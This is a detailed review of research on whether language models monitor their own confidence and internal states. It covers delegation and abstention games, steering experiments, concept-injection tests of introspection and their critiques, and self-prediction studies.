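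Consistency is 0 when a model gives each of four options 25 per cent, and 0.88 when it gives one option 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, whether or not that option is right. On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was badly overconfident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

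On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed true accuracy instead. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outsider's knowledge, because a model that has seen its results on many arithmetic questions can predict its results on similar ones, as a teacher could. They regard consistency as first-person knowledge because the model reads it from its own state. Consistency was also the signal that worked on unfamiliar topics. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, the predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy.

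Under the five tests, the consistency signal is a candidate for privileged access, since an observer who sees only the question cannot see how the model's probabilities are spread. The training left the networks unable to answer questions, so the experiment shows only that the hidden states contain this information and that a probe can learn to extract it, not that ordinary models use it. The signal also need not be a second-order representation. A network that spreads its probabilities over several answers differs from one that strongly favors a single answer, whether or not any part of the network represents that spread.

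If confidence mostly follows consistency, a model should be most overconfident about things it has learned wrongly or incompletely. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports something close to this. Its experiments weakened models by making them smaller, degrading part of their memory, cutting their reasoning short, or storing their weights less precisely. They also tested models that answered from supplied evidence. Models with similar accuracy often differed sharply in calibration and overconfidence, depending on where their competence came from. Partial or outdated memories produced much stronger overconfidence than complete ignorance or reliance on supplied evidence.

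For example, a model that never learned the name of a company's chief executive has several weak candidates and no reason to favour one, so its confidence is appropriately low. A model that learned the name two years ago may give it without hesitation after the person has left. It has no internal sign that anything is wrong, and better access to its own states would not help it much, because the error is in what it remembers.

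### Games borrowed from animal research

Ackerman tested self-monitoring without asking models about themselves, because they can imitate the self-descriptions in their training text. Animals can't report what they know, so researchers who study them let an animal decline a trial when it is unsure, or see whether it prepares for a future need, for instance by choosing a tool. Ackerman adapted these ideas into two games and tried them on 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. The games used multiple-choice and short-answer questions about difficult science and obscure facts.

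#### Answering or delegating

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a simulated teammate, and the goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. In the version that Ackerman (2026) presented at the ICLR conference, the model and the teammate first answer 50 questions separately, and the model is shown which ones the teammate got right. It then chooses whether to answer or pass each new question. Sounding confident or modest doesn't improve the result, and the model does best by answering the questions it can and passing the teammate those it would probably get wrong.

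A model could also do fairly well by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how closely its decisions to answer or pass matched whether it had earlier answered the same questions correctly, after controlling for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. This partial correlation is 0 if no relationship remains and 1 if the remaining relationship is perfect.

Many models scored reliably above 0, but few did so on all four sets of questions, and none scored above 0.3. Newer models generally did better. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also compared the decisions with how uncertain the model had been the first time. This is a fairer test of whether a model uses its confidence, since it does not penalise the model for being confidently wrong. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on this test.

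Visible signs of difficulty often influenced the models' decisions to delegate as much as confidence did, or more, and the models often misread these signs. Several were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, though they were better than average at those. Almost 30 per cent of the visible features that predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. The models had some access to their own uncertainty but often acted on a mistaken general idea of what is hard.

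Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than either member would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions. Most of the other teams did substantially worse than their better member. OpenAI's models had a strong tendency to answer questions themselves, and some models tended not to delegate even when their teammate had made no mistakes. Ackerman suspects that this tendency comes from post-training. If so, a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong may still score poorly because it tends not to delegate.

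Ackerman found that models could still succeed when they had to write only whether they would answer or delegate. This weakens the objection that models just pick "delegate" from the list of options when no answer stands out, without any self-monitoring. It is harder to rule out that companies have trained some models to know which kinds of question they are bad at, though models did just as well on obscure facts for which such training is unlikely.

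#### Avoiding an earlier answer

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can tell which answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose another. A person in this position could notice which answer came to mind and pick a different one.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". The score is the increase in changed answers from the neutral version to the game, divided by the largest increase possible. A model that changes 20 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 60 per cent in the game scores 40/80, or 0.5, which is about the highest score of any model.

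Ackerman also checked whether models could be changing their answers by choosing at random, picking something implausible or making their choices noisier. Random guessing would not have produced the models' above-chance accuracy on questions they had first got wrong. A model that avoids its first choice should tend to pick its original second choice, unlike one that picks implausible options. Noise would spread the probabilities more evenly across the options. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had such results on one set, when it was not using extended reasoning.

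Unlike people, even the successful models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure. Someone unsure of an answer has trouble working out which one they gave before, and so should find it harder to avoid. The models that did best on this task were not the ones that did best at delegating, which suggests that knowing what one would answer and knowing whether it is right are separate abilities.

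The two games are better evidence of privileged access than confidence ratings are, because Ackerman controlled for many cues that an outsider could use. The games do not rule out every such cue, though, and the effects that remain are small.

### Does confidence cause a model to hold back?

Ackerman's models delegated more when they had been unsure, but this doesn't prove that the uncertainty caused them to delegate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened directly. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Every question had a right answer among its options, although the instructions warned that some might not.

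The models' confidence in the first round predicted which questions they would decline to answer in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as the question's topic and wording. The confidence that the models stated in words also helped to predict when they would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities of their answers, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

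The causal test used the open model Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They then subtracted the average hidden states for the low-confidence questions from those for the high-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the model's hidden states made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This is the evidence that the control test requires, because changing the self-assessment changed the action.

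But the vector may contain more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The difference between the groups therefore includes how attractive abstaining was, and adding the vector could directly make the model less likely to abstain. The link between first-round confidence and abstention does not have this problem, because the first round had no option to abstain. Together, the two results are good evidence that confidence influences abstention, at least on questions of this kind. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions.

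Some other models also rarely hold back from answering. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* tested how well 20 models judged their answers afterwards and whether they asked for a hint or took another alternative to answering. Claude Sonnet had the highest score for judging its answers, but both it and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku also judged its answers well, and asked for a hint in 13.9 per cent of cases. Gemma 27B was much worse at judging its answers and answered directly only 36.1 per cent of the time. Across all 20 models, the two abilities correlated at only 0.17, though 20 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

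The figure for Sonnet shows that a model can assess itself well with hardly any visible effect on its behaviour. It does not by itself show bad decisions, because answering directly is a failure of control only if a hint would have helped. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, were available by April 2026, and later ones may behave differently.

### Choosing which tasks to attempt

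In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. They turned off extended reasoning so that models could not solve a task before predicting the result. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

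In the next experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model earned a dollar if it solved the task, lost a dollar if it failed, and neither gained nor lost money if it declined. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

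The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. A contract is worth taking if the chance of success is above one half, or somewhat higher for a cautious model. A model that estimates its chances at 80 per cent will accept, but if its real chances are 50 per cent, it will lose half the time. Barkan and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to wrong self-assessments, which the models did use in their decisions. Claude Sonnet in the battery had the opposite problem, since its self-assessments were good but rarely changed what it did.

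Experience helped some of the models, all of which could see their earlier attempts and results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. Sonnet's greater selectivity let it profit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could do, which had not improved. For instance, a model that accepts half the contracts it is offered and succeeds at 65 per cent of those it accepts earns an average of 15 cents per contract offered. Sonnet's stated estimates of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, so Barkan and colleagues attribute much of the change to caution.

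The last experiment used longer programming jobs, in which a model could use tools up to 70 times and had to estimate its chances of success after each step. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as the work went on. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. They quickly grew confident about jobs they would complete, but they also gradually became more confident about jobs they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Several improved again when asked to review the finished work.

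### Adjusting after the attempt

Trent Cash and colleagues had language models and people predict how well they would do at tasks such as forecasting American football games and identifying drawings, and then estimate how well they had done. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups were overconfident beforehand and had similar success rates, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. Cash gave the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then guess that they got about 16.

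The people in this example learned something from answering, perhaps by noticing that many of the drawings puzzled them. A model that had recorded its uncertainty on each question could do the same, so its failure to adjust suggests that it either keeps no such record or does not use it. Sonnet's progress in the contract game does not contradict this, because the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded, and it could lower its expectations based on those results, as an observer could.

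The comparison does not show that people are better at every kind of self-monitoring. Liu and colleagues point out that some commercial models separate their right answers from their wrong ones better than people do on particular tasks, including forecasting football games. They add that such experiments often have fewer than 50 questions. A model can rank its answers well by confidence and still greatly overestimate how many are right.

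### The cost of longer reasoning

In the programming experiments, reasoning models predicted their success no better than other models did, and some did worse, even though a model that writes out its reasoning has more of its own thinking to examine. In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha and colleagues report five experiments on 17 models from five families. Larger models reasoned better, but they were not consistently better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some families, the smallest models were best at this.

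Sha and colleagues trace the problem to the written reasoning. Long, deterministic chains of steps improved the models' answers but made it harder for the models to assess themselves accurately. When the researchers trained small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, the small models acquired the same weakness.

A likely explanation is that the last step of a chain of reasoning follows almost automatically from the earlier ones. A model that misreads a digit early on and then calculates flawlessly will be almost certain of its wrong total. Ackerman saw something similar in the Delegate Game, where models that reasoned at length ended up nearly certain of their answers, which left little variation in confidence for their decisions to track. There may have been doubt when the model chose one path over another, but the probability of the final answer no longer reflects it. Liu and colleagues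 note that all the tasks in the study involved manipulating digits, so the effect may be smaller where an argument depends less on each step.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found a related problem in small models, where training for reasoning could make them worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge. Models also expressed more confidence when their reasoning was short. This is a sensible rule, since easy questions need less reasoning. But anyone who can see the reasoning could apply the same rule, so this kind of confidence would not pass the test for privileged access.

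Reasoning models also have to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at judging whether further effort will pay off, and cite a study in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not tell how long its own reasoning was. They also describe a method that detects signs of reflection during reasoning and stops the model once its reasoning seems sufficient. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35 per cent with little loss of accuracy. The decision to stop came from the added method, which used signs that the model produced but did not act on by itself.

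## Can language models detect changes to their own internal states?

When a model reports low confidence, researchers don't know what state it is really in, so they can only compare its report with the answer key. Better statistics can't remove this limitation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, Jack Lindsey instead put a known state into a model and tested whether the model could detect it. In the year since, other researchers have repeated, extended and disputed the result.

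### How concept injection works

The first step is to find a list of numbers that stands for a concept. Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded its hidden state at one layer, just before it began to reply. He did the same with many other words and subtracted their average:

*v*(bread) = *h*(bread prompt) − average *h*(prompts about other words)

The subtraction removes what all these prompts share, such as being requests for information, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the state for bread is (3, 1, 2) and the average is (1, 1, 1), the vector for bread is (2, 0, 1). Other contrasts work too. For example, subtracting the state for an ordinary prompt from the state for one in capital letters gives a vector that the model associates with shouting.

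The model then reads a prompt that has nothing to do with bread. The prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, software adds the vector to the model's hidden states at one layer:

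*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

At a strength α of 2, a state of (0, 5, 1) becomes (4, 5, 3), and all later layers use the altered numbers. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so the model can't tell from the prompt whether one occurred.

The last step is to score the reply. Lindsey used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge. If the injected concept is bread, the scoring works like this:

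| The model's reply | Does it count as introspection? |
|---|---|
| It notices nothing | No |
| It talks about bread, then reports an injected thought about bread | No, because it could have learned this from its own text |
| It reports an injected thought about an apple | No, although it did detect something |
| It reports an injected thought, then names bread | Yes |

The order matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. A model that has already written three sentences about bread can infer the concept from that text, as any reader could. Lindsey requires that a report be accurate, that it depend on the state it describes, and that this dependence not run through the model's reading of its own output. Lindsey calls the last requirement internality.

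Lindsey's fourth criterion is that the model must register something about its state before reporting it. He doesn't show this directly, but he argues that asking the model whether it detects an injected thought provides indirect evidence. A vector for bread should push the model towards the word "bread", but it has no obvious connection with "yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model needs some intermediate step to give that answer.

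### What the Claude models noticed

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, along with versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, meeting the conditions on about 20 per cent of trials when he injected the vector about two-thirds of the way through the network at the best strength. At very high strengths, the model became incoherent. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognising that anything was wrong.

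The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Their true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 3 per cent, far below the 20 per cent success rate. The success rate depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

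The model was best at detecting abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal. Random vectors had to be much larger before the model detected them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. At a suitable strength, the model detected reversed concept vectors, which point in the opposite direction, about as well as the originals. A reversed vector for bread has no obvious meaning, and the words the model gave for such vectors followed no clear pattern, so it could apparently detect an injection without being able to identify it.

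#### Owning up to a word

In another experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test while injecting the vector for bread into the model's hidden states before the forced reply. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the same vector after the forced reply did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare the forced word with what it had been preparing to say, which it can retrieve through the stored keys and values.

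This experiment is closer to ordinary self-monitoring than the first, because the model uses information about its earlier states to decide whether to disown a reply. But the ability is still narrow. Injecting the vector worked best slightly over halfway through the network, and injecting it at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts had no such effect. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation for his results is a set of separate circuits, each suited to one introspective task.

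#### Thinking of aquariums

Lindsey also tested whether models could change their hidden states on request. He told a model to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, and measured how closely its hidden states matched the aquarium vector. They matched more closely than when he told it not to think about aquariums, although some trace of the vector remained in that case too. Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling it to.

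All the models could do this, regardless of their general ability. In Opus 4.1, the trace had faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the text. The result agrees with the citrus experiment in Anthropic's later workspace study. Lindsey cautions that such control may not require introspection, because the model may be using the same mechanisms that let it talk about a topic on request.

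### Does an injection just push the model towards "yes"?

Adding a large vector to a network's hidden states disrupts its processing, which might make a model say yes to all kinds of questions. The absence of false reports in ordinary trials doesn't rule this out, because the model received no vector in those trials. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking the Claude model unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and it did not say yes more often.

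Results from open models, whose weights anyone can download, were less reassuring. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Godet on Mistral-22B, in which injections raised the probability of "yes" about as much when the model was asked whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was asked about injected thoughts. The forum post *Introspection or entropy* uses the same kind of comparison and argues that current open models meet neither Lindsey's internality criterion nor his fourth criterion.

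*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than those that did best in Lindsey's tests. Part of the model's apparent success on yes-or-no questions came from a general shift towards answering yes. That shift did not explain its success on a harder task, which required it to choose between ten sentences. The paper describes the result as partial introspection.

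Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions closer to the original one. They injected concepts into Qwen3-235B and asked whether another model had received an injection, whether researchers had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the model said yes about another model as often as about itself, so its reports at those layers provide no evidence of introspection.

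At some earlier layers, the model answered yes to the question about itself more often than to any of the others. Even there, at one of the better settings, 29 per cent of its coherent replies claimed a feeling of having hands, and 16.3 per cent affirmed the story about the cow. A raw detection rate from such a model therefore includes many answers that merely agree with the question. The evidence for detection is the difference between the rates, and Lederman and Mahowald still found one.

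Macar and colleagues tested whether injections work by pushing hidden states along a single "yes" direction. If they did, a vector and its opposite could not both make the model report an injection. The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's, such as bread from justice, and injected the difference in both directions. Both directions led to reports in 23.3 per cent of cases for pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B was good at detecting, and in 3.2 per cent for pairs it was bad at detecting.

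They also swapped parts of the vectors between easily detected concepts and poorly detected ones. They found the single direction that best separated the two groups. Replacing the part of an easily detected vector along that direction lowered detection from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent, and replacing the rest of the vector instead lowered it almost as much, to 44.4 per cent. A push along one direction may therefore explain some of the reports, but not all of them.

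The injected vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. Macar and colleagues tested this with a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. Gemma still detected injections at a moderate rate and made no false reports. Lindsey had earlier offered Opus 4.1 a free choice of topic if it noticed nothing, and its detection rate barely changed.

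### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald extended the test to 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. They counted only coherent replies and scored detecting an injection separately from naming the right concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6 and 53.9 per cent of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3 and 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

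Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 such trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. The true rate of false reports could be as high as about 10 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama. The lowest detection rates are therefore weak evidence of detection, but the highest are well above these figures.

The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. A model that had partly identified the concept of bread should sometimes guess flour or toast. Instead, the wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, which are good guesses for a model that cannot identify the concept at all.

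Three further experiments separated noticing from naming:

- Lederman and Mahowald inserted the concept word into the model's earlier reply, so that it appeared to have said "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." This helped naming more than noticing at every layer.
- They stopped the injection when the model began its reply. Qwen noticed almost as many injections as before, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
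- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while right ones took between about 15 and 43, depending on the layer.

The most natural reading is that the model notices that something is off, says so, and guesses the concept. If the injection continues while the model writes, it eventually pushes the right word into the text. Naming the concept correctly is then no evidence of introspection, because the injection would have produced the word anyway. This affects how to read Lindsey's 20 per cent, which required the model both to notice the injection and to name the concept. Lindsey thought that noticing was the interesting part, and that it was unsurprising for a model to name the concept once it had noticed.

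It may also help explain a failed replication. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes tests on the same Llama model at many strengths and several layers, in which no reply met Lindsey's strict definition. A model that can tell something is wrong but usually guesses "apple" would do badly by that definition. This can't be the whole explanation, since Lederman and Mahowald found that the model named the right concept in up to 12.9 per cent of replies. Results seem to depend a lot on the prompt and on how strictly researchers grade the answers.

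Lederman and Mahowald point out that people may be similar. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour afterwards without realising it. On this view, a model that truthfully reports a disturbance and then invents its content is introspecting much as people do. But such a signal would not help much in correcting one's thinking, since one still wouldn't know what to correct.

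### How a report comes about

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, and the model reported about 39 per cent of the injections, with no false reports. To trace how the injections led to these reports, they used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of a network. A transcoder breaks a layer's computation into "features", each of which responds to a particular kind of content.

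The features that mattered most, which Macar and colleagues call gates, made the model say no. They are active by default and respond to text in which someone gives a negative answer to a question. An injection produces a "yes" mainly by switching them off.

Other features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, do the switching. Each carrier responds more strongly as the injection gets stronger, but only for vectors that point in certain directions. Some carriers relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

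The researchers tested this account by intervening at both stages. When they set the gates back to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

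This is more elaborate than a rule that triggers when a hidden state gets too large. It also passes the test for privileged access, since the reports depend on internal events while the prompt stays the same. The experiments don't establish second-order representation, though, because a gate that normally promotes "no" and stops doing so under enough unusual input need not represent anything about the model. Singh and colleagues mention the study only as a first step towards such evidence.

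### Detection that models deny

Gemma's gates develop during post-training. Before post-training, the model reported detecting an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues also tested copies of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved after each stage of training. The ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

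Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. Companies train their models to refuse some requests, and models also learn to deny that they have thoughts or internal states. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that drives refusals. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They then trained a single vector, which they added to the network permanently. It raised detection of concepts that were not in its training data by about 75 percentage points, with no false reports. (Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, went further and trained models specifically to detect injections.)

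*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected and what it reported. The researchers injected a concept only while the model was processing an earlier part of the conversation, and stopped before asking about it, so any trace of the injection had to reach the answer through the model's stored keys and values. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, but according to *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a forum summary by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, the injection made "yes" very slightly more probable.

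Kulveit and colleagues used the logit lens to find out where the signal went. This method applies the network's last step to hidden states from earlier layers to show which words the model would predict from them. The middle layers contained clear signs of detection, but these faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in a language model might work, the model reported 39.9 per cent of injections, up from 0.3 per cent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

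Kulveit and colleagues also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. The informative prompt raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If all nine concepts were equally likely, perfect identification would require log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the answers given with that prompt contained about a third of the available information. The researchers take this to rule out generic noise, since noise would not make the right answer more likely.

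Lederman and Mahowald argue that this doesn't contradict the apple result, because an injection leaves traces that make its concept more probable for some time afterwards. If the concept was bread, the model will be more likely to pick "bread" from the nine options even if it hasn't detected the injection. The nine-concept test doesn't clearly distinguish this effect from recognition. The rise from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent is better evidence, because it concerns whether the model notices an injection, and false reports hardly increased.

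### The gaslight experiment

All of these studies compare trials in which researchers altered the model's states with trials in which they did not. Singh and colleagues point out that the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials in which researchers altered it, so even perfectly accurate reports can't show whether the model detected that somebody altered its state or only that its state was unusual.

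Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call gaslighting. They injected nothing and used only the text of the prompt to push the model towards a concept. Such a prompt may well put the model in an unusual state, but nobody has tampered with its hidden states. A model that specifically detects tampering should answer no, while one that detects anything unusual should answer yes.

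Singh and colleagues tried this on four open models. All four often mistook the gaslight trials for injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The researchers conclude that the models' reports track unusualness in general and provide no evidence that the models monitor their hidden states.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* that noticing an anomaly can be a form of introspective access rather than an alternative to it. They say it meets Lindsey's criteria if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model reading its own text, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. A comparison with people partly supports this view, since someone can know that they feel dizzy without knowing whether they are ill or stood up too fast.

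The disagreement is partly about how broadly to define "introspection". Singh and colleagues have the stronger case on what the reports mean, because the models answered a question about tampering incorrectly. The distinction also matters in practice, because a model that can't distinguish a strange prompt from an internal change can't determine whether to distrust the prompt or its own processing.

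Lindsey injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking of. All the Claude models did both well above chance, so the injected concept didn't simply replace the text or mix with it. But each question indicated which kind of information to look for, whereas in the gaslight trials the model has to work out where the concept came from without that cue.

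### Asking where instead of whether

In a comment on the post *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, one researcher described injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. Every trial included an injection and the model had to locate it, so a bias towards answering "yes" couldn't improve its score. Larger models did better at this task.

Zou and colleagues ran a more demanding version of the test. Their prompt contained ten labelled words, and they either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They read its choice from the probabilities of the first token of its answer, so the model could not get clues from its own earlier output and they did not need another model to judge the answer. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

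They labelled the words with digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled. The table shows each model's average over these six versions, with its worst and best results in brackets.

| Model | Found the right position | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

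These are strong results for small models, though Zou and colleagues had first kept only the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. The wide ranges are also a reason for caution, because an ability to sense one's own states should not depend so much on whether the labels are digits or letters. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported an injection in 87 per cent of the trials that had none.

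Two control experiments narrowed down the explanation. When Zou and colleagues injected random vectors of the same size, the models located them less often than chance, so the size of the disturbance alone could not explain the models' success. When they replaced the labelled words with the concept words, without injecting anything, accuracy stayed low. This second control partly answers the gaslight objection, because the models did not simply point to an unexpected word. But one odd word in a list has a much weaker influence than a prompt that pushes the model towards a concept, and it may not have made the models' states unusual enough to test the objection properly.

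Zou and colleagues also found that 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3 or 4 per cent of each model's attention heads, influence whether the model reports an injection at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports. An injection makes the router heads attend more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected this attention to another word, that word became the most common answer in all three models, although the effect was weaker in Gemma.

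The division between noticing and specifying resembles what Lederman and Mahowald observed in models' behavior. However, the two studies of mechanisms identified different components. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much in the larger Gemma model, and that most of the computation took place in the feed-forward networks between the attention operations. They tested heads and layers one at a time, whereas Zou and colleagues selected their gate heads as a group, and the two teams asked different questions of different models. Answering "was there an injection?" may also use different mechanisms from answering "which word did it affect?", as Lindsey's experiments with forced replies suggested for other tasks.

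For these tasks at least, the localisation results rule out the simplest version of the objection that the models are just more inclined to answer yes. They don't show whether the models represent their own states, because a network can pick out the odd one among ten hidden states just as it can among ten words.

### What outsiders cannot test

The broadest re-examination so far is Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), written for the research organisation Eleos AI. Shiller repeated the published experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. Shiller also examined how models' correct answers relate to their tendency to deny, as AIs, that they have mental states.

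Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, and he thinks they generally weaken the case for it, though he doesn't think a definite conclusion is possible yet. His argument depends partly on the assumption that there is no reason to think current training methods are likely to produce introspection. Someone who did expect them to produce it would find the same mixed results less damaging.

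He also notes that nobody outside the leading companies can directly test the most plausible candidates. Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to Claude's hidden states, so Singh and colleagues had to run their gaslight trials on open models. Lindsey's Claude models showed no general shift towards answering "yes", while several open models did. Claude may be different, or the difference could come from the choice of questions or prompts.

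Shiller argues that simpler explanations account for much of the evidence from open models, so researchers with special access now have to show that their models are an exception. Running the gaslight trials on Claude would be an obvious first step.

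## Do language models know things about themselves that an observer could not infer?

Concept injection requires access to a model's hidden states. Another kind of test requires only the model's answers, so researchers can also use it on commercial models. One model predicts its own behaviour, and a second model with the same information about the first predicts that behaviour too. If the first model's predictions are more accurate, it may have privileged access to something the second lacks. The result depends on the choice of observer, just as you can probably predict your own lunch order better than a stranger can, but perhaps no better than someone who has lived with you for years.

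### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, the researchers quoted "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the model's continuation. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". They also asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. They asked about properties of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could respond to the prompt and ignore the rest of the question. They did not let the models write out any reasoning.

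At first the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each one, training the finished model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on prompts held back from training, though the types of question were the same.

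| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had only a 0.8 percentage point advantage in predicting itself.

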